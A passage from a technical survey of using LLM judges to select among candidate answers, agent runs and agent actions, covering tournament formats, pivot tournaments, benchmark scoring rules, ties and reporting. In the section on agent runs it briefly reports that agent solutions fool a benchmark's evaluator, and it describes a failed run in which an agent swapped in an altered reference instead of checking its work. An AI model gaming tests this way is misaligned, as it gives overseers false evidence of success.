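| Swiss | 12 | 70.3 | 98.0 | 1.940 | 0.173 |

All three tournaments beat approval in every column, and the differences among the tournaments are small and inconsistent. Double elimination takes twice as many matches as a knockout, yet it did worse on optimality with GPT-5.2.

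The Swiss tournament should perform about the same as the knockout. With eight candidates and three rounds, the four winners of the first round meet each other in the second, and the two still unbeaten meet in the third. The only candidate with three wins is therefore the one that would have won a knockout with the same draw. *The efficacy-competitiveness frontier in the Swiss system* (2026) notes that such a tournament always puts the best player first if the better player always wins, and the same is true of a knockout. The other five Swiss matches affect only the lower places. The gaps between these two rows mostly reflect variation between draws.

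A full round-robin picked correct candidates more often than the knockout. Guan and Du ran all 28 matches for each of GPT-5.2's Chess Validity problems, and the candidate with the most wins was correct 75.7 percent of the time. That is 17 more problems than the knockout got right, and not far below the oracle's 80 percent. When the pool contained a correct candidate, the round-robin picked one 95 percent of the time, compared with 87.5 percent for the knockout.

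The knockout achieved 69 percent of the round-robin's gain over a single attempt with a quarter of the matches, and Guan and Du conclude that it captures most of the available signal. But the round-robin gained a further 5.7 points, which is more than any difference among the smaller tournaments. They report no result for a knockout with four times as many votes per match, which would have used the same budget as the round-robin.

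### Where the experiments agree

All three experiments found a benefit when the judge saw candidates together, but the strength of the evidence depends on how the budgets were matched. V1-Infer beat single scores when both used the same number of calls. When joint rating and repeated scoring had the same dollar budget, joint rating did better on mathematics and puzzles but not on programming.

In the aspect experiment, approval and comparison did not have equal budgets. The knockout took 70 calls (seven matches, five verifiers and two presentation orders), while approval took 40 (eight candidates and five verifiers). Each knockout call also contained two solutions, so the judge read 3.5 times as much solution text as it did for approval. With that budget, approval could have repeated each vote about three times. The general comparison with five votes used the same number of calls and the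 same solutions as the comparison by aspect, so the evidence for aspects depends much less on how the budget is measured.

The experiments also all show that extra calls to the same judge soon add little accuracy. Kwok and colleagues found this when they ran V1-Infer on Terminal-Bench V2 as a baseline for their pivot tournament. V1-Infer's accuracy was 64.6 percent with one comparison per candidate, 65.6 percent with three and 65.5 percent with seven.

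None of these budgets accounts for time. SCORPIO draws its groups without using earlier ratings, so all its calls can run at once. V1-Infer needs six successive rounds for 16 candidates at its highest budget, so the user may wait about six times as long for it, even on the same budget.

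## Experiments on selecting agent runs and agent actions

An agent is a language model that works through a task in steps. At each step it writes an action, such as a shell command. A program called the harness executes the action, and the model reads the output before it writes the next one. A selector can choose among several complete runs of the task, or it can choose among several sampled actions at every step, with the harness executing only the chosen one.

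Agent runs take much longer to produce than ordinary answers. Kang, Hachiuma and colleagues (2026), in *Mid-Harness*, timed a 9B agent on Terminal-Bench 2.1 and found a median of about 28 steps and 10.5 minutes per task. Pools are small as a result, usually three to five runs. The labels mostly come from tests that inspect the result, so they don't depend on another LLM's judgment. But the tests can be cheated. *Agent-as-a-Verifier* reports solutions that fool the benchmark's evaluator, and a judge that correctly rejects such a solution is marked wrong.

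A complete run can also be too long to read conveniently, so the operator has to choose what to show the judge. *Agent-Editing World Model* (2026) shows its judge only the final answers for search tasks and only the code changes for SWE-Bench Pro, but it shows complete runs for Terminal-Bench, which has no separate patch to extract. *Scaling Agents for Computer Use* (2025) turns each run into a short narrative of what the agent did and has the judge compare the narratives. Final answers, code changes and narratives can all leave out the step that went wrong.

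Some published comparisons of judging formats measure each format differently. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026) has an agent judge its own runs one at a time or compare them in a sequential scan. It measures single judgments by the share of correct runs the agent accepts, and the scan by whether the selected run is correct. An agent that accepted every run would score 100 percent on the first measure, although its judgments would give no basis for choosing among the runs.

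### Expected scores for complete runs

The most detailed study of run selection is *LLM-as-a-Verifier*. Kwok and colleagues give the judge, usually Gemini 2.5 Flash, a task, a criterion and two runs. The judge analyses both runs and rates each on a 20-level scale. The levels are letters, so each is a single token whose probability the program can read. A run's reward, R, is its expected score averaged over all criteria and repetitions. For programming tasks, the three criteria are whether the run meets all the requirements, whether the output has the right format, and whether the logs are free of signs of failure. With the default eight repetitions, each pair takes 24 judgments.

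In one example, a judge scored the complete records of two attempts to speed up a slow database query without changing its output. In the successful run, the agent waited five minutes for the original query to finish and compared its output with the new query's. In the failed run, the agent gave up waiting, added indexes to a copy of the database and used that copy's output as the reference, so it never checked the new query under the original conditions. Over 100 repetitions, whole-number scores from 1 to 5 were higher for the successful run 12 times and tied 88 times, which amounts to 56 percent accuracy if ties are broken at random. Expected scores were right 69 times on the same scale and 77 times on the 20-level scale.

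#### What happens to the gain when ties count as half

Across many pairs, the advantage of expected scores depends on how one counts ties. GPT-5.5 doesn't provide its token probabilities, so Kwok and colleagues gave its written reasoning to Gemini 2.5 Flash and read the probabilities from Gemini. They compared the resulting expected scores with GPT-5.5's own whole-number scores from 1 to 10, and counted a pair as correct only if the successful run scored strictly higher. A selector that breaks ties at random would be right on half of them, so the fourth column adds half the tie rate. All figures are percentages.

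| Repetitions | Whole-number scores | Tie rate | Whole-number scores, ties as half | Expected scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74.9 | 10.9 | 80.4 | 80.1 |
| 4 | 77.6 | 7.0 | 81.1 | 81.0 |
| 16 | 79.1 | 5.0 | 81.6 | 81.2 |

The reported gain of 5.2 points with one repetition disappears. The expected scores separated the tied pairs, but apparently no more accurately than chance. Gemini is the weaker of the two models, so it may have lost some of the information GPT-5.5 had.

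The main experiment, which used only Gemini, supports the same conclusion. Expected scores were right on 74.7 percent of pairs with one repetition and 77.5 percent with 16. Whole-number scores reached 74.7 percent only with 16 repetitions, and still tied on 5.5 percent of pairs. If ties count as errors here too, breaking them at random would raise accuracy to about 77.4 percent. On pairs of robot videos, expected scores were right 87.4 percent of the time and whole-number scores 70.8 percent, but ties could explain this larger gap if whole-number scores tied on a third of the pairs.

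Repeating the judgment raised accuracy by only 2.8 points. If the judge's errors had been independent, 16 votes that were each 74.7 percent accurate would together have been right more than 95 percent of the time, so most errors must have recurred across votes. Splitting the question into three criteria also helped a little. Judging by one criterion was right on 75.2 to 76.4 percent of pairs, and combining all three was right on 78.3 percent.

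### The Probabilistic Pivot Tournament

A round-robin of 20 runs takes 190 comparisons, or 4,560 judgments at the default settings. The Probabilistic Pivot Tournament keeps only the opening ring, which balances the positions, and the comparisons that involve a pivot. For N runs and a small number k of pivots, the number of comparisons then grows as N times k instead of N<sup>2</sup>.

The tournament adds up probabilities of winning, but these are not realistic estimates. The program rescales R to lie between 0 and 1, then applies the Bradley–Terry formula to the difference between two runs' rescaled scores. A run with the highest possible score has a probability of only 1/(1 + e<sup>−1</sup>) = 0.73 of beating one with the lowest. The formula is almost linear over this narrow range, so the tournament in effect ranks runs by their average lead in score over their opponents.

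So if a run's score didn't depend on its opponent, a complete round-robin would rank the runs exactly as separate scores do. Any advantage of the round-robin must come from the additional judgments or from the judge scoring a run differently when another is shown beside it.

A run's result also depends on how strong its opponents are. Suppose six runs have fixed rescaled scores, A 0.9, B and C 0.8, and D, E and F 0.3, and the tournament has two pivots. If A stands between B and C in the ring, its average lead is only 0.1. B and C each have a weak neighbour too, so they average 0.2 and become the pivots. A has already met both pivots, so it plays no further matches. B and C each go on to meet all the weak runs, which raises their average leads to 0.28, and both finish ahead of A even though A beat them. This happens in one ring in ten. Kwok and colleagues divide by the number of comparisons,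 which corrects for how many opponents a run had but not for how good they were.

Positions are balanced only within the ring. The published algorithm lists the non-pivot first in every second-stage pair. If the prompt keeps that order, a judge with position bias will favour or penalise the pivots as a group. Kang and colleagues randomise the order in their version.

#### Pivots against the full round-robin

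Kwok and colleagues tested the tournament on Terminal-Bench V2 with 20 runs per task. A single run succeeded 52.6 percent of the time.

| Format | Comparisons, all tasks | Share of round-robin | Accuracy of the pick |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 pivot | 2,570 | 20% | 65.8% |
| 3 pivots | 4,723 | 36% | 66.2% |
| 5 pivots | 6,609 | 50% | 66.3% |
| 9 pivots | 9,630 | 73% | 67.1% |
| Full round-robin | 13,111 | 100% | 67.4% |

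One pivot achieves 89 percent of the round-robin's gain with a fifth of its comparisons. Results improve steadily with more pivots, as expected, but the benchmark has 89 tasks, so the difference between one pivot and the round-robin is less than one and a half tasks. The pivot tournament's lead over V1-Infer, which reached at most 65.9 percent, is similarly small. The table doesn't include pivots chosen at random, so it can't show how much the ring helps in choosing good ones.

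### The gains on complete runs

The headline results come from much smaller pools.

| Benchmark | Runs per task | Average run | Pick | Oracle | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench V2 | 5 | 83.1% | 86.5% | 92.1% | 38% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | 3 | 76.1% | 78.2% | 84.4% | 25% |

On Terminal-Bench, GPT-5.5 produced all the runs, and selection gained three tasks. On SWE-Bench Verified, a set of 500 software issues, the three runs came from three different models. The best of these, Claude Opus 4.5, resolved 76.8 percent alone, and selection improved on that by 1.4 points, or seven issues. On MedAgentBench, which tests work with simulated patient records, selection raised Claude Opus 4.8's score from 70.2 to 73.3 percent.

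These results provide little evidence about the pivots. With three runs, the ring already contains every pair, so the tournament is a round-robin. With five runs and two pivots, the tournament makes eight or nine of the ten possible comparisons.

Another experiment compares the formats directly. On SWE-Bench Lite, where a single attempt resolved 23.5 percent of issues, pointwise scoring picked correct patches for 29.7 percent, V1-Infer for 31.0 percent and the pivot tournament for 33.0 percent. On the HMMT mathematics problems, V1-Infer and the pivot tournament tied at 73.3 percent, ahead of pointwise scoring at 63.5 percent. Kwok and colleagues give the pivot tournament a smaller budget than V1-Infer, two comparisons per candidate instead of three. But that budget counts each pair once, and at the default 24 judgments per pair, the pivot tournament would have made many more calls than either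 of the other methods.

#### An independent run of the tournament

*LLM-as-an-Improver* (Tomihari and Ichikawa, 2026) used the pivot tournament as a baseline for its own method. The candidates were ordinary answers, five per programming problem and three per reasoning problem. Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3-32B each judged their own answers, with two pivots, three criteria and four repetitions.

The tournament did better than taking the first answer in 11 of the 16 combinations of model and benchmark, tied in two and did worse in three. The average gain was 1.2 points with Gemma and 1.5 with Qwen. On the 1,055 problems of LiveCodeBench, the largest programming set, Gemma rose from 83.2 to 87.6 percent, while an oracle would have reached 88.9. Qwen rose only from 78.1 to 78.6, while an oracle would have reached 79.6. The same tournament format therefore recovered 77 percent of the possible gain for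 Gemma and 32 percent for Qwen. The judges could also use compilation results and public tests on these problems, so some of Gemma's gain may have come from those rather than from reading the code well.

Choosing among Gemma's five programs took 156 seconds per problem on average, compared with 40 seconds to generate them. Tomihari and Ichikawa caution that batching and caching differed between runs.

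### Selecting each action before the agent executes it

Kang and colleagues use a judge to select individual actions during a run. At every step, their system samples four or eight actions from the same history, the judge picks one, and the harness executes it. The system discards the others. The judge receives the task, the history and the proposed actions, but not the reasoning behind them. The main agent is TMAX-9B, a model trained for terminal tasks, which also serves as the judge unless otherwise stated. The test set, TerminalBench-Lite, has 98 usable tasks, each run three times.

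In the listwise format, the judge sees all the actions in one call and names the best. In the pointwise format, it scores each action from 0 to 10. In the pairwise format, it scores two actions from 1 to 10 and names a winner, and the program computes the same weighted win rates as V1-Infer. With four actions, the judge makes all six comparisons of a full round-robin. With eight, it uses a ring and four pivots, which takes 22 to 25 comparisons, only slightly fewer than the 28 in a round-robin.

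The table gives the percentage of successful runs. Without selection, it was 50.0.

| Judge and format | 4 actions | 8 actions |
|---|---|---|
| TMAX-9B, listwise | 49.3 | 51.0 |
| TMAX-9B, pointwise | 52.7 | 52.4 |
| TMAX-9B, pairwise | 54.4 | 54.8 |
| TMAX-9B, pairwise, one-token verdict | 52.7 | 56.1 |
| Trained TMAX-9B, pairwise | 55.4 | 57.1 |
| Trained TMAX-9B, pairwise, one-token verdict | 54.4 | 59.2 |
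| GPT-5.6 Sol, listwise | 64.6 | 68.0 |

With the untrained judge, the pairwise format did best of the three, but it led pointwise scoring by five runs out of 294 with four actions and seven with eight. The 95 percent interval for its gain over no selection is −0.7 to 10.2 points, so this experiment can't show whether a difference half as large between two formats is real. The prompts also differ in how much the judge writes. A pairwise verdict must include 45 to 160 tokens of reasoning about evidence and likely effects, whereas a listwise verdict can use at most 30 words to justify a choice among all eight actions.

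Changing the judge had a much larger effect than changing the format. With eight actions and the listwise format, results were 17 points higher with GPT-5.6 Sol as the judge than with TMAX-9B, while the three formats with TMAX-9B differed by less than four points. GPT-5.6 Sol made one call per step and could choose only among actions that TMAX-9B had proposed, so TMAX-9B was often proposing good actions and then failing to choose them.

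Kang and colleagues narrowed the gap slightly by fine-tuning a copy of TMAX-9B on about 117,000 of GPT-5.6 Sol's comparisons. On separate tasks, the copy's choices matched GPT-5.6 Sol's on 75 percent of pairs, up from 59 percent before training, but the success rate rose by only 2.4 points with eight actions to choose from.

#### What the comparisons cost

With eight actions to judge, the untrained judge wrote about 600 tokens per run in the listwise format, 7,000 in the pointwise format and 125,700 in the pairwise format. Pointwise scoring could have rated every action about 18 times with the tokens used by the pairwise format, but the study doesn't include averaged scores.

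In the one-token variant, the judge answers "A" or "B" without written reasoning, and the program averages the probabilities of these two tokens over all of an action's comparisons. With the untrained judge, the total number of tokens written, including the agent's own, fell by 63 percent, but the estimated cost of a run fell only from 17.4 to 13.8 cents. Most of the cost comes from input tokens. With the trained judge, the median comparison had about 6,500 input tokens, and the system makes more than 20 comparisons at every step. At the prices in the paper, the 125,700 tokens cost only 1.6 cents, so part of the 3.6-cent saving must come from other differences between the two sets of runs.

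Leaving out the reasoning did not reliably improve the picks. The one-token verdict did worse in six of eight comparisons. For both 9B judges, it did better with eight actions but worse with four. It also did worse for the 4B and 27B versions of TMAX, both trained and untrained.

### How far results on runs apply to actions

A judge of actions has to predict what an action will do, while a judge of complete runs can read what happened. In one example from Kang and colleagues, the task required a server on port 9090. One proposed command first killed every process whose command line contained "9090" and then started the server. Its own command line contained "9090", so it could have killed itself before starting the server. The trained judge gave it a 7 and the better alternative a 5. Mistakes about what a command does or whether it can run made up 67 percent of the trained judge's clear errors,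 as classified by another LLM.

The same model can also do well at one kind of selection and badly at the other. Kang and colleagues had each TMAX model choose among three of its own complete runs with the pivot tournament, and separately among eight actions at each step. The table shows the change in success rate, in percentage points, when the judges were untrained.

| Model | Choosing among 3 runs | Choosing among 8 actions |
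|---|---|---|
| TMAX-4B | −4.1 | +2.7 |
| TMAX-9B | +5.1 | +4.8 |
| TMAX-27B | +2.4 | +2.0 |

The 4B model picked worse runs than chance but seemed to pick useful actions. The evidence for this difference is weak because the intervals for all three action gains include zero.

Repeated judgments helped a little in selecting complete runs, but this benefit may not carry over to selecting actions either. When the trained 9B judge gave five verdicts per pair of actions instead of one, success fell from 57.1 to 53.4 percent. This difference of 11 runs may be due to chance, but it gives no reason to generate five times the output.

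Single actions are harder to study than complete runs because nobody has labelled them as right or wrong. Every judging format can be tested on the same pool of complete runs, such as the 20 runs per task used for the pivot tournament. But choosing a different action changes the rest of the run, so testing action selection requires new runs for each format, and the measured differences between formats partly reflect random variation between those runs.

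Selecting runs and selecting actions both improve success. In a separate test on Terminal-Bench, Kwok and colleagues raised the success rate of Gemini 3 Flash from 49.8 to 54.3 percent by selecting among nine actions per step. The two kinds of selection can also be combined. Selecting actions alone with the trained judge gave 57.1 percent success, the same as choosing among five ordinary runs, at about a third of the estimated cost. When the 9B model then chose among three runs produced this way, success rose to 66.3 percent.

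The advantage of pairwise comparison is less certain to carry over to stronger judges. The only test of all three formats on actions used a 9B judge, and Kang and colleagues ran GPT-5.6 Sol only in the listwise format because of its cost. A judge as strong as GPT-5.6 Sol might gain little from seeing the actions two at a time.

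## How scoring rules and candidate pools change the measured gain

The experiments so far varied the judge, the format and the budget. An evaluator also has to choose a baseline, a rule for what counts as success, a set of candidates and a way to handle ties. These choices can change the measured gain even if the judge stays the same.

### The baseline

Suppose a judge's picks average 0.65 in quality on a dataset where the oracle gets 0.80, the greedy response 0.60 and a random pick 0.55. The judge gains 0.05 over the greedy response out of a possible 0.20, so its normalized helpfulness is 0.25. It gains 0.10 over a random pick out of a possible 0.25, so its recovery is 0.40.

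A reader can convert one figure into the other if the report also gives g, the recovery of the greedy response. With R for the judge's recovery and h for its normalized helpfulness,

$$h = \frac{R - g}{1 - g}$$

In the example, g is 0.2. On the JETTS leaderboard, the random pick's normalized helpfulness of −0.193 implies that g is about 0.16. Themis, in last place at −0.149, then has a recovery of about 4 percent, and the leader's 0.177 becomes about 31 percent. (The conversion is rough because the leaderboard averages over many datasets and generators.)

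The most useful baseline is the response the operator would return without a judge. If the candidates come from several models, that is usually a response from the best single model. In the SWE-Bench Verified experiment with the pivot tournament, selection achieved 25 percent of the possible gain over the average run, but only 18 percent of the possible gain over the best of the three models.

### What counts as a win

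Many benchmarks don't run a tournament. They give the judge a response labelled as the best, together with some worse ones, and check whether the judge prefers the labelled response. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *RMB*, use a strict version of this test for scalar reward models and LLM judges. Each best-of-n item has one winner and at least two losers, and the judge passes only if it prefers the winner to every loser:

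$$\text{Pass} = w_1 \times w_2 \times \cdots \times w_L$$

Here L is the number of losers in the item, and w<sub>k</sub> is 1 if the judge prefers the winner to loser k and 0 otherwise. A single mistake makes the product zero. The judge's accuracy is the average of this product over all items.

Suppose a judge picks the better response in 90 percent of pairs and its errors are independent. Among four responses, the best one wins all three of its comparisons with probability 0.9<sup>3</sup> = 0.729. In a knockout it needs only two wins, so the judge selects it with probability 0.9<sup>2</sup> = 0.81. The next table compares several rules for four responses under the same independence assumption.

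| Rule | Judge right on 90% of pairs | Judge that guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Win a knockout or a round-robin | 81% | 25% |
| Get the highest of four separate scores | 78% | 25% |
| Beat all three rivals, one call per pair | 73% | 12.5% |
| Beat all three rivals in both orders | 53% | 1.6% |

The last row depends on how the judge's errors in the two orders are related. A judge that makes the same mistakes in both orders still passes 73 percent of the time, while one that is always right in one order and right 80 percent of the time in the other passes 51 percent.

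Separate scores do better than pairwise verdicts under the all-must-win rule because all three comparisons use the same score for the winner. If that score is too low, the winner may lose several comparisons at once, so the errors fall on fewer items. (The 78 percent assumes normally distributed errors in the scores.)

The results in *RMB* fit this pattern. When the test changed from pairs to best-of-n items, LLM judges lost an average of 19 percentage points on helpfulness and 22 on harmlessness, while scalar reward models lost 17 and 16. Some individual models differed much more. On helpfulness, Llama 3.1 8B as a judge was right on 67.5 percent of pairs but passed only 36.5 percent of best-of-n items. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, a scalar reward model, was right on 65.3 percent of pairs and passed 47.2 percent of best-of-n items.

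Neutral answers, as well as independent errors, may have contributed to Gemini 1.5 Pro's fall from 66.1 to 29.9 percent on harmlessness. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues found that LLM judges sometimes gave neutral answers when asked about harmful content. A single neutral answer is enough to fail an item because it doesn't choose the winner.

Two entries in the results are probably mistakes. The two Skywork-Critic judges have the same harmlessness scores on pairs as on best-of-n items (61.4 percent for one and 57.8 percent for the other). Zhou, Zheng and colleagues take this as a sign that these judges are unusually good at best-of-n. But the average drop reported for LLM judges, 22 points from pairs to best-of-n, matches the other entries only if these two judges dropped about 16 points each.

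The labels also limit the scores. The preference labels in *RMB* come from GPT-4 Turbo's ratings of every response, and human annotators agreed with them on 75 percent of the helpfulness pairs they checked. A judge that always agreed with those annotators would therefore fail many items, especially those with several losing responses. Claude 3.5 Sonnet agreed with the labels on 84 percent of pairs, so a judge's high score may partly reflect preferences the judge shares with GPT-4 Turbo.

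### Fitting a pairwise judge to RewardBench 2

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) uses a rule closer to ordinary best-of-n selection. In five of the six subject areas, the judge must pick the one correct response from four, so random guessing is right 25 percent of the time. LLM judges either read all four responses and choose one, or rate each response separately.

Leading models score at least 20 points lower on this benchmark than on the original RewardBench, which has only one wrong response per prompt. The new prompts are harder, but the larger number of responses also lowers the scores. By the calculation above, a model that is right on 90 percent of pairs would pick the correct response from four only about 78 percent of the time, even if the wrong responses were no harder to reject.

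The sixth area, Ties, contains questions with several correct answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. The judge must score every correct answer above every wrong one. The result also depends partly on whether the gap in scores between correct and wrong answers is larger than the spread among the correct ones. A judge that only names the better of two responses doesn't produce these gaps.

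Researchers have adapted the benchmark to pairwise judges in different ways. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) leaves out the Ties area because it doesn't fit the evaluation setting, which reduces the benchmark from 1,865 prompts to 1,763. Leaving out an area can change the ranking. In the results of Malik and colleagues, Claude Opus 4 leads Claude 3.7 Sonnet by 76.5 percent to 75.4 when averaged over all six areas, but without Ties, Claude 3.7 Sonnet leads by 77.0 percent to 75.0.

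*Open Rubric System* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2026) keeps the Ties subset of RewardBench 2 and compares each pair of responses in both orders. The judge first identifies the differences between the two responses, then writes weighted criteria for that pair and compares the responses on each criterion. If the winner changes with the order, the verdict is "Same". With Qwen3-235B as the judge, this method scores 90.7 percent on RewardBench 2, compared with 86.1 percent for a pointwise version.

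The accuracy a judge needs to score 90.7 percent depends on how "Same" is counted. If the correct response must beat all three rivals and "Same" counts as a failure, the judge has to be right in both orders on about 97 percent of pairs, assuming independent errors. If "Same" is worth half a point and the response with the most points wins, the judge can make more mistakes and still score 90.7 percent.

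The 4.6-point lead over the pointwise version doesn't measure the effect of the format alone either. Jia and colleagues refined the judge's general guidelines by searching for the text that gave the highest accuracy on pairs, which may favour the pairwise version. The pairwise judge scored only 85.4 percent with the original guidelines, so refining them made slightly more difference than changing the format.

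### The candidate pool

When Landesberg's main test included the deliberately bad response, recovery rose from 21.0 to 67.2 percent and the global correlation rose from 0.47 to 0.82, although the judge was the same and no better at choosing between the ordinary responses.

For example, in the earlier pool with qualities of 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68, a judge that rates all four responses equally has a recovery of zero. If we add a response worth 0.10 and the judge rejects it, the judge's pick still averages 0.74, but a random pick from all five averages only 0.61. Recovery rises to 45 percent, although the user gets the same quality as before.

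If the greedy response is the one worth 0.70, the judge's normalized helpfulness is 0.21 with or without the bad response, because the greedy and best responses stay the same. With a fixed baseline, an evaluator therefore can't raise the gain by adding poor candidates.

#### One generator or several

When the candidates come from several models, a judge can do well by recognising which model wrote each response. Suppose two candidates come from a model that is right 80 percent of the time and two from a model that is right 40 percent of the time. A judge that recognises the stronger model's style and picks one of its two responses at random is right 80 percent of the time. A random pick from all four is right 60 percent of the time, and an oracle 98.6 percent if errors are independent. The judge therefore recovers 52 percent of the possible gain over a random pick, but the operator could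 get the same accuracy by calling the stronger model once.

*RMB* draws its candidates from 14 models, while RewardBench 2 uses 20 models and some human-written responses. Some of the wrong responses in RewardBench 2 come from models instructed to make subtle factual errors, and others answer a slightly altered prompt. A judge may find these easier to reject than the natural mistakes of a single model. Landesberg found a recovery of 86.7 percent with pointwise scores on 300 RewardBench 2 prompts, compared with 31.8 percent on 512 mathematics problems. Both sets had four candidates per prompt.

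The closest comparison between the two kinds of pool uses GPT-4.1-mini. Its recovery was 43.6 percent on Landesberg's mixed pools and 2.2 percent when all four candidates came from Llama 3.3 70B. Lower recovery is expected when all the candidates come from one model, but the second test had only 24 prompts and used different reference labels. The mixed pools also have limited variety, since three of the four responses come from that same Llama model.

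Zhou, Zheng and colleagues also tested whether benchmark scores predict performance in actual best-of-n selection. They had scalar reward models choose among five responses, either all from one model or one from each of five small models. They didn't build mixed pools from large models because the reward models tended to favour one model's responses. Scores on best-of-n items generally predicted the results better than scores on pairs did. The test left out LLM judges, so it doesn't show whether an LLM judge's score on *RMB* predicts its reranking gain.

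#### The number of candidates

A larger pool raises some measures and lowers others. In Landesberg's idealised model without ties, recovery doesn't depend on the size of the pool. But with a within-prompt correlation of 0.27, the gain in quality grows from 0.28 standard deviations with 4 candidates to 0.48 with 16, because the best candidate in a larger pool is better.

If a judge gets credit only when it prefers the best response to every other candidate, adding candidates lowers its score. A judge that is right on 90 percent of pairs would prefer the best response to all 15 others only 21 percent of the time. In a knockout with 16 candidates and one correct response, the same judge would pick the correct one 66 percent of the time. The number of losing responses varies between items in *RMB*, so its averages combine tests of different difficulty.

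### Ties

JETTS shows how much the result can vary between the worst and best tie-breaks. Even the ordinary rules a program would use in practice give different gains.

Suppose the judge ties all the candidates on half of the prompts in the dataset from the start of this section, and its picks average 0.70 on the other half. If the random baseline is 0.55 and the greedy baseline is 0.60 on both halves, breaking ties at random gives an average of (0.70 + 0.55)/2 = 0.625. If the program instead breaks ties by taking the first response in the list, and the greedy response is always first, the average is (0.70 + 0.60)/2 = 0.65. Normalized helpfulness is 0.125 with the first rule and 0.25 with the second, although the judge's scores are identical.

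Averaging the quality of all tied responses gives the same expected result as breaking ties at random, but removes the variation from random tie-breaking. It is therefore better for offline evaluation of a system that will break ties at random. Taking the first tied response is safe only if the program shuffles the list. If a benchmark always stores the correct response first, a judge that gives every response the same score would appear perfect.

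How ties are counted also changes accuracy on pairs. In Landesberg's main data, the judge's scores agree with the labels on 67.6 percent of the pairs where neither the scores nor the labels are tied. Counting a tie as half right lowers the figure to 55.2 percent. If a tie counted as wrong, as it does for scalar reward models in *RMB*, the figure would be about 20 percent.

### Reporting only the best setting

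The JETTS leaderboard shows only each judge's best format, so it doesn't show the large gap between SFR-Judge 70B's round-robin and rating results. Reporting only the best format also gives judges that support several formats more chances to do well. Malik and colleagues also report the better of the two settings for each LLM judge, so neighbouring judges in their table may have used different formats.

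The wording of the prompt can matter as much as the format. On the helpfulness items in *RMB*, asking Llama 3.1 8B to reason step by step raised its pass rate from 36.5 to 46.9 percent. It lowered Mistral Large's from 67.8 to 65.9 percent, and a longer list of criteria lowered it to 62.9. An evaluator who tries several prompts and reports the best one should choose it on separate data, because the highest of several noisy results is too high on average.

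### What a report should state

Landesberg's checklist for evaluating judges includes the within-prompt correlation, the tie rate, recovery and top-1 accuracy, all measured on candidates as similar to each other as those in actual use. Readers also need to know how the evaluator obtained these figures. The table gives an invented example of a report with enough detail to interpret the gain.

| Item | Example |
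|---|---|
| Format | Knockout; the judge reasons and then names the better response; full prompt included |
| Order handling | Both orders for every pair; a third call in random order if the verdicts differ |
| Tie rule | The judge may not declare a tie |
| Baseline | Greedy 60%, random pick 55%, oracle 80% |
| Pool | One greedy and seven sampled responses from the same model, at temperature 1 |
| N | 8 |
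| Budget | At most 21 calls per problem, with the average number of tokens read and written |
| Interval | Gain over greedy of 5.0 points, 95% interval 1.9 to 8.1, from 1,000 problems |

The confidence interval should come from resampling whole prompts, as Landesberg does, because responses to the same prompt aren't independent. Labelling every prompt may be unnecessary. Landesberg used labels for a random tenth of the 5,000 prompts and estimated recovery at 23.2 percent, with a 95 percent interval from 17.3 to 29.1. That interval is narrow enough to show that the judge beats a random pick, but too wide to detect a difference of a few points between two formats.

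Even a fully reported run shows only the combined effect of the judge and the format. To separate them, an evaluator needs to run a second judge under the same conditions to see how much of the gain comes from the judge, and a second format with the same judge, pool and budget to see how much comes from the format.
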